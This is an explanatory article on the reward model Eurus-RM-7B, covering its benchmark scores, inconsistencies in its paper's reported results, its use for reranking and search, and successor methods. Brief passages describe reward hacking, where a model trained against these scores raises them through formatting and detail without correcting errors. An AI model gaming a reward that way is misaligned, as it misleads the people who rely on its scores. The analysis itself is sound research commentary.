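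Eurus-RM-7B did not necessarily rely on the same cue. If UltraInteract had taught it to prefer GPT's style, that preference should have lowered its score here, because a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers. Its score of 79.9% is mild evidence against such a preference, though the fine-tuned GPT-4 may write quite differently from the models behind UltraInteract.

The mathematics pairs use problems from MATH, which also supplied some of the training problems in UltraInteract. Lambert and colleagues took their pairs from the test portion of PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of graded solutions. The Eurus team filtered for overlap, so the same problems are unlikely to appear in both, but Eurus-RM-7B had still trained on thousands of problems of the same kind. Its mathematics score is therefore a better measure of how well it grades familiar types of problem than unfamiliar ones.

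### When the worse answer looks better

In the original paper, Eurus-RM-7B stood out most on the Chat-Hard section, where it scored higher than every other model listed. In the benchmark team's run, it scored 65.6% on that section. It chose correctly on 93 of 100 ordinary pairs in one subset and 29 of 37 in another, but on only 177 of the 319 adversarial pairs (55%).

The adversarial pairs come from LLMBar, a test designed to fool language models that act as judges. In the largest group, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction, so it may be fluent and accurate but doesn't do what the user asked. Eurus-RM-7B picks the better answer in 53.0% of these pairs. In a second group, where GPT-4 wrote the related instruction, it scores 55.4%.

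Those scores were good for the time. Starling-RM-34B gets only about 43% of the same 319 pairs right, so it tends to score the wrong answer higher. Eurus-RM-7B mostly avoids that bias, but it also seldom detects the problem.

Length alone does not explain its successes on easier pairs. One Chat subset pairs answers from a strong and a weaker model whose average lengths are almost equal, at 1,790 and 1,774 characters. Eurus-RM-7B gets 97.9% of these right, about the same as on the other Chat subsets, while GPT-4 Turbo gets 88.4%. Individual pairs can still differ in length, and the subset doesn't test cases where the worse answer is longer or better formatted.

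*RM-Bench* (2024) tests that more directly by measuring whether a reward model can detect subtle errors in attractively styled answers. Eurus-RM-7B scores 65.9% overall, with 60.2% on mathematics and 56.9% on code. On the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scores 40.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Differences between the benchmarks may explain why Eurus-RM-7B scores 92.8% on code in RewardBench but only 56.9% in RM-Bench. RewardBench's buggy programs are nearly identical to the working ones, so the bug is the main difference. RM-Bench also varies the presentation, and Eurus-RM-7B appears to give presentation a lot of weight. The errors in RM-Bench may also be harder to spot. A language model's answers to one prompt usually differ in both content and presentation, so RM-Bench is probably closer to how reward models are used in practice.

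This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model trained against these scores could raise them by improving its formatting and adding detail without correcting its errors.

### Refusals and other languages

The Safety score of 81.2% also averages strong and weak results. When a harmless request only sounds dangerous, such as a novelist asking how to describe an assassination, Eurus-RM-7B prefers the helpful answer to the refusal in 94.8% of pairs. On a matching set of prompts that a model should refuse, it prefers the refusal in 93.5% of pairs.

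It does worse on the more extreme prompts. It scores the harmful answer above the refusal on 30 of 100 prompts written to draw out dangerous content, and on 28 of 100 written to draw out offensive content. Starling-RM-34B makes 16 and 3 such errors. On a further set of questions that models should decline, Eurus-RM-7B gets 58.1% right and Starling-RM-34B gets 61.8%.

With little safety data in its training mix, UltraRM-13B scores the refusal higher on only 30% of the dangerous prompts and 28% of the offensive ones. Eurus-RM-7B, which was trained partly on UltraSafety, does much better, but anyone using it to train a chatbot would still need another safeguard.

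Accuracy also falls outside English. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a multilingual version of RewardBench, reports 67.3% accuracy for Eurus-RM-7B across 23 languages. The benchmark team's English results average 82.8% over four sections, which suggests a loss of around 15 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different evaluations and may weight the sections differently.

### Agreement with people, and the GPT-4 claim

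Of the two tests of agreement with human judges, AutoJ covers many kinds of request, including code and mathematics, and MT-Bench consists of comparisons between chatbot answers. Both versions of the paper claim that Eurus-RM-7B agrees with people more often than any existing model, including GPT-4. The scores behind the claim changed a great deal between versions:

| Model and version | AutoJ, code | AutoJ, mathematics | AutoJ, overall | MT-Bench |
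|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, both versions | 69.2 | 51.4 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, April 2024 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, conference version | 87.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 79.4 |

Eurus-RM-7B's lead over GPT-4 on AutoJ grew from 2.6 points to 18.8, while the scores of GPT-4 and the other competing models stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the change in the main text of the conference paper, where they still write that GPT-4 is ahead on coding. The new table puts Eurus-RM-7B 18 points ahead on coding, so they evidently updated the numbers without revising the text around them.

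In the April version, every AutoJ code score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 120, and every mathematics score to a whole number out of 72. The competing models' scores fit these totals, but the new Eurus scores fit totals of 80 and 40. It looks as if the later evaluation dropped a third of the code pairs and almost half of the mathematics pairs for Eurus-RM-7B only.

Ties are the most obvious explanation. People can call two answers equally good, but a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so removing ties would make its task easier. But the April evaluation can't simply have counted 40 tied code pairs as errors, because Eurus-RM-7B would then have got at most 80 of the 120 right, and it got 81. That evaluation must have given credit for at least one of the pairs that were later dropped, perhaps through some rule for predicting ties. Whatever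 the cause, the conference version appears to compare Eurus-RM-7B and GPT-4 on different sets of pairs, so Eurus-RM-7B's large lead there should not count as evidence.

The April figures are a fairer basis for the claim. In them, Eurus-RM-7B is slightly ahead of GPT-4 on AutoJ, far ahead on mathematics (though with only 72 pairs), slightly behind on code and nine points ahead on MT-Bench. But GPT-4's scores probably still come from earlier publications, and its evaluation may have differed in other ways.

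Lambert and colleagues independently tested Eurus-RM-7B and three newer GPT-4 models on MT-Bench's human judgments. Eurus-RM-7B agreed with people 69.6% of the time, and the GPT-4 models 71.6 to 72.0%. The best model in their table reached 72.5% and PairRM 65.0%, so the test hardly separates strong models from one another. Eurus-RM-7B was slightly behind GPT-4, at a tiny fraction of the running cost.

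Eurus-RM-7B agreed with GPT-4's MT-Bench judgments more often, 82.2% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 82.1%. Some of Eurus-RM-7B's agreement may come from its training on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

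## Does it improve other models' answers, and who has used it since?

Eurus-RM-7B improved the results of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model from Mistral AI, on all four tests in which it chose among 16 of that model's answers. But it missed most of the possible gain, and on competition mathematics it barely beat a majority vote. Other researchers have used it mainly as a baseline, and its developers have moved on to a different kind of reward model.

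### Reranking Mistral's answers

Yuan and colleagues used Eurus-RM-7B to rerank 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each problem. They compared the results with reranking by Starling-RM-34B and with self-consistency, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 16 samples. These figures are the same in both versions of the paper. "One answer" is the paper's "top logits" score, presumably for Mistral's most probable answer. The ceiling counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 samples is correct.

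| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Starling-RM-34B | Eurus-RM-7B | Ceiling | Share of possible gain captured by Eurus-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 43.3 | 40.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 92.7 | 7% |
| MBPP (coding) | 35.3 | 37.1 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 37% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.7 | 52.8 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 80.4 | 33% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 35.5 | 22% |

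The shares are higher when measured from a random pick among the 16 samples, which scores 40.2 on GSM8K and 8.5 on MATH. By that measure, Eurus-RM-7B achieves 43% and 33% of the possible gain. A random pick from two samples scores higher, at 45.0 and 11.5. The number of samples shouldn't affect a random pick's score, so the later samples were probably weaker, though the paper doesn't explain why.

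On MATH, Eurus-RM-7B's lead over majority voting shrinks as the number of samples grows, from 2.4 points with 4 samples to 1.3 with 8 and 0.5 with 16. At 16 samples, majority voting was still improving, while the reward model's results had almost levelled off. On GSM8K, the lead stays above four points. Majority voting works less well for code because two correct programs rarely match, so a reward model can help more there.

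Reranking many answers is harder than choosing between two, because a single wrong answer with an inflated score can displace the correct one. These gains may therefore seem small for a model that picks the better answer in over 80% of RewardBench's pairs. Suppose one of 16 answers is correct, and the reward model has an 80% chance of scoring it above each wrong one. If the comparisons were independent, the correct answer would rank first only 3.5% of the time. The true figure is higher because an answer that outscores one wrong answer is more likely to outscore the others.

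Starling-RM-34B beats Eurus-RM-7B on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which come from MATH, but when it reranks Mistral's answers to MATH problems, it does worse than a random pick.

Yuan and colleagues write that Eurus-RM-7B outperforms Starling-RM-34B at reranking. This is true on MBPP, GSM8K and MATH at every sample size. On HumanEval, Eurus-RM-7B trails with 2 samples (44.5 against 47.6), 4 samples (45.7 against 47.0) and 8 samples (47.6 against 49.4), and leads only with 16. These gaps are two to five of HumanEval's 164 problems, so neither model has a clear lead. In the appendix, they write that "our reward models" are always the most accurate except with two samples on HumanEval. This is true only if that phrase includes the experimental versions, one of which ties with Starling-RM-34B at 4 and 8 samples.

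### How familiar the test problems were

The problems in the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, resemble the model's training data, because UltraInteract uses nearly all the problems from both datasets' separate training sets. Those problems supply about 70,000 of UltraInteract's original 220,000 pairs, or nearly a third. The paper states that MATH is the only training dataset that also appears in its evaluation, but its reranking and tree-search experiments also use GSM8K.

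The eight-word overlap filter should have kept out copies of the test problems, but it could miss reworded ones. HumanEval and MBPP are fairer tests of transfer because neither is among UltraInteract's sources.

The 16 reranked answers also came from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, one of the four models that wrote UltraInteract's incorrect attempts, so Eurus-RM-7B had trained on many of that model's mistakes. Because all 16 answers come from the same model, the reward model can't succeed just by distinguishing GPT's writing from another model's, although it could still score answers higher for looking more like GPT's.

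### Guiding a search

The conference version adds an experiment in which Eurus-RM-7B guides a model as it writes an answer, using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution in stages. The answering model proposes several next steps, and the search follows a promising one, extends it and obtains a score. It then passes the score back along the branch, so that later rounds search more where scores were high.

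Yuan and colleagues tested this on 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 alone | 25.8 | 6.4 |
| Search guided by Starling-RM-7B | 44.8 | 6.6 |
| Search guided by Eurus-RM-7B | 46.6 | 9.2 |

The gains over Mistral alone are large on GSM8K and modest on MATH, where 14 more problems were solved. Eurus-RM-7B's lead over Starling-RM-7B comes to 9 problems on GSM8K and 13 on MATH, which could be partly chance. (The text of the paper gives 46.8 for GSM8K where its table has 46.6.)

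The low starting scores are a bigger problem. In the reranking experiment, the same Mistral model solved 45.7% of GSM8K and 12.1% of MATH with a single answer, and reranking 16 samples raised those scores to 57.3% and 17.3%. The guided search only about matches the single-answer score on GSM8K and falls below it on MATH. A different prompt or choice of problems might explain the lower start, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The paper also doesn't give the search settings or specify whether Eurus-RM-7B scored finished solutions or partial ones, which it wasn't trained to judge. The experiment shows that search helped under its own conditions, but it doesn't show that search is a better use of the reward model than reranking.

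### Tests by another group

The most detailed outside test is in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They used six reward models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers from three newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Each of the six tasks had 500 test problems. Their own method, SWIFT, uses the answering model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while writing. SWIFT calculates a score and a weight for each token, and the answer's reward is the weighted average of the scores.

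They also fine-tuned Eurus-RM-7B on SWIFT's training data, which has 6,000 problems per task and eight answers per problem. They kept the original loss, with both L_BT and L_DR. The table averages accuracy over the three answering models and three sample sizes.

| Task | Eurus-RM-7B as released | Best of the other five reward models | Eurus-RM-7B fine-tuned | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
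| GSM8K | 84.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 46.5 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 50.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through flips) | 72.0 | 71.2 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

Compared with a single answer, the released Eurus-RM-7B raises average accuracy from 45.7 to 51.0 on MATH and from 71.0 to 84.8 on GSM8K, so it also helps with answers from models other than Mistral. HellaSwag is better evidence of transfer, because its task, choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, is unlike anything in UltraInteract. Accuracy on HellaSwag rises from 61.5 to 73.8, the best result of the six reward models.

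Eurus-RM-7B clearly fails on AQuA-RAT. Ministral-8B gets 56.6% with one answer, but accuracy falls to 48.4% when Eurus-RM-7B chooses among 4 answers, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. Random scoring would leave accuracy about the same, so Eurus-RM-7B must systematically score wrong answers above correct ones, and a larger pool gives it more wrong answers to choose from.

Guo and colleagues don't explain the drop. Format is a plausible cause, since under the task's instructions an answer counts as wrong unless it gives a single letter in a box. A reward model trained mostly on free-form solutions could prefer a solution that finds the right value but never gives the letter. Fine-tuning raised the 64-answer result to 71.0%, which fits a format problem better than an inability to judge algebra. Two of the other reward models also lowered Ministral-8B's results on this task with 16 and 64 answers,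 but by less.

SWIFT beats the released Eurus-RM-7B on every task, but SWIFT had trained on problems from the same tasks and on answers from the same models. A fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned Eurus-RM-7B, which SWIFT still beats by 6.4 points on MATH and 8.0 on Imbue, but by less than a point on GSM8K and CoinFlip. SWIFT has at most about 300,000 parameters, compared with 7 billion for Eurus-RM-7B. The fine-tuning adjusted only small add-on matrices, and a fuller run might have narrowed the gap. For someone with checked answers and access to the answering model's internals, a tiny specialized scorer looks like the better choice.

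Most other papers that use Eurus-RM-7B also study the model itself. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) includes it in a set of reward models. *RM-R1* (2025) compares it with reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. It reports that one such model of about the same size averages 72.4 on RM-Bench, 6.5 points above Eurus-RM-7B.

There seems to be no well-known case of another group training an answering model on Eurus-RM-7B's scores or using them to filter a dataset. The licence allows both, and developers could do either without reporting it.

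### Why a benchmark score may not carry over to training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark results predict usefulness. Its benchmark is a harder successor to RewardBench, and most questions require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers then used reward models for reranking and reinforcement learning.

In a test of reranking, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Average benchmark score and average reranking performance had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The benchmark is therefore generally a good guide to reranking, though individual models can still do better or worse on a particular task than their scores would predict.

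The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good answering models.

The exceptions were reward models of a different lineage from the answering model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, and training Tulu 3 with them often failed to improve it. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause these failures. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

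One reason for the difference is that reranking leaves the answering model unchanged, while reinforcement learning keeps shifting it towards answers that score well, including kinds that neither the benchmark nor the reward model's training data covered. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the spread of scores matters. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of an answering model's attempts, the scores provide little training signal, even if the ranking is right.

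They advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to rebuild it from their own model, rather than reuse the finished weights. Eurus-RM-7B is most closely related to Eurus-7B-SFT, so its RewardBench score does little to predict how well it would train a Llama or Qwen model. Rebuilding it is also difficult because the training code and the 240,000 added pairs are missing.

### Step scores without step labels

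Eurus-RM-7B gives one score to a complete answer, so it can't show where a solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, but training one requires labels for each step. Math-Shepherd labels them automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking how often it succeeds. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, that takes 80 extra solutions per problem.

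Several of the Eurus authors found a way around this. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, gave up the added scoring layer and returned to the log-ratio reward that DPO, KTO and NCA use, with π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

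$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token, and a step's reward is the sum of its terms. The experiments used β = 0.05. With that value, if π is twice as likely as π_ref to write the first step of a three-step solution, a tenth as likely to write the second and equally likely to write the third, the step rewards are about 0.035, -0.115 and 0, which suggests that the second step contains an error.

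The running total up to step t, called q_t, also has a meaning:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from that point. The equation holds because e^{r/β} is the ratio π/π_ref. Averaging that ratio over the reference model's completions leaves the ratio for the part already written, since π's probabilities for all completions add up to 1. So q_t is a kind of forecast of the final reward, between the average reward and the best one.

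This identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole answer, but the accuracy of both depends on training, which requires checking only the final answer. One of the losses Yuan, Li and colleagues tried is the classification loss behind L_DR, applied to the new reward and to single answers instead of pairs.

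The researchers trained their implicit reward models on about 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract, with eight new solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the models by reranking up to 64 answers to each MATH problem. The implicit models outperformed all six existing reward models in the comparison, including Eurus-RM-7B. However, they started from a stronger base and specialized in mathematics, so the gap with Eurus-RM-7B can't be attributed to design alone. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is more informative because the researchers rebuilt that method. It did worse than the implicit models, and collecting its step data took 38.8 times as much computation as training on final answers. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model brought no further improvement.

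*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats implicit models as a separate category, and *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies them to machine translation.

### What replaced the fixed reward model

The Eurus project's next step was PRIME, the reinforcement learning method behind its Eurus-2 models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how it works. The answering model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a check of the final results labels each answer correct or incorrect. An implicit reward model learns from those labels during the run and supplies a reward for each token. PRIME combines the token rewards with the reward for a correct final answer, compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, and makes the ones that do better more likely.

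Eurus-RM-7B's weights would stay fixed during such a run, so an answering model could keep exploiting any error in its scores. PRIME's reward model trains on the answering model's latest attempts, which gives it a chance to correct such errors. PRIME also checks the final answer without relying on a learned score. Its two models develop together, which should reduce the kind of mismatch Malik and colleagues observed.

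Step rewards can still go wrong because adding them up also adds up their errors, so a model can benefit from a few steps with undeservedly high scores. The same survey describes PURE, a method designed to address this problem by judging a solution on its worst step. PRIME also needs problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't replace Eurus-RM-7B for the conversation and safety judgments that model was meant to learn from UltraFeedback and UltraSafety.
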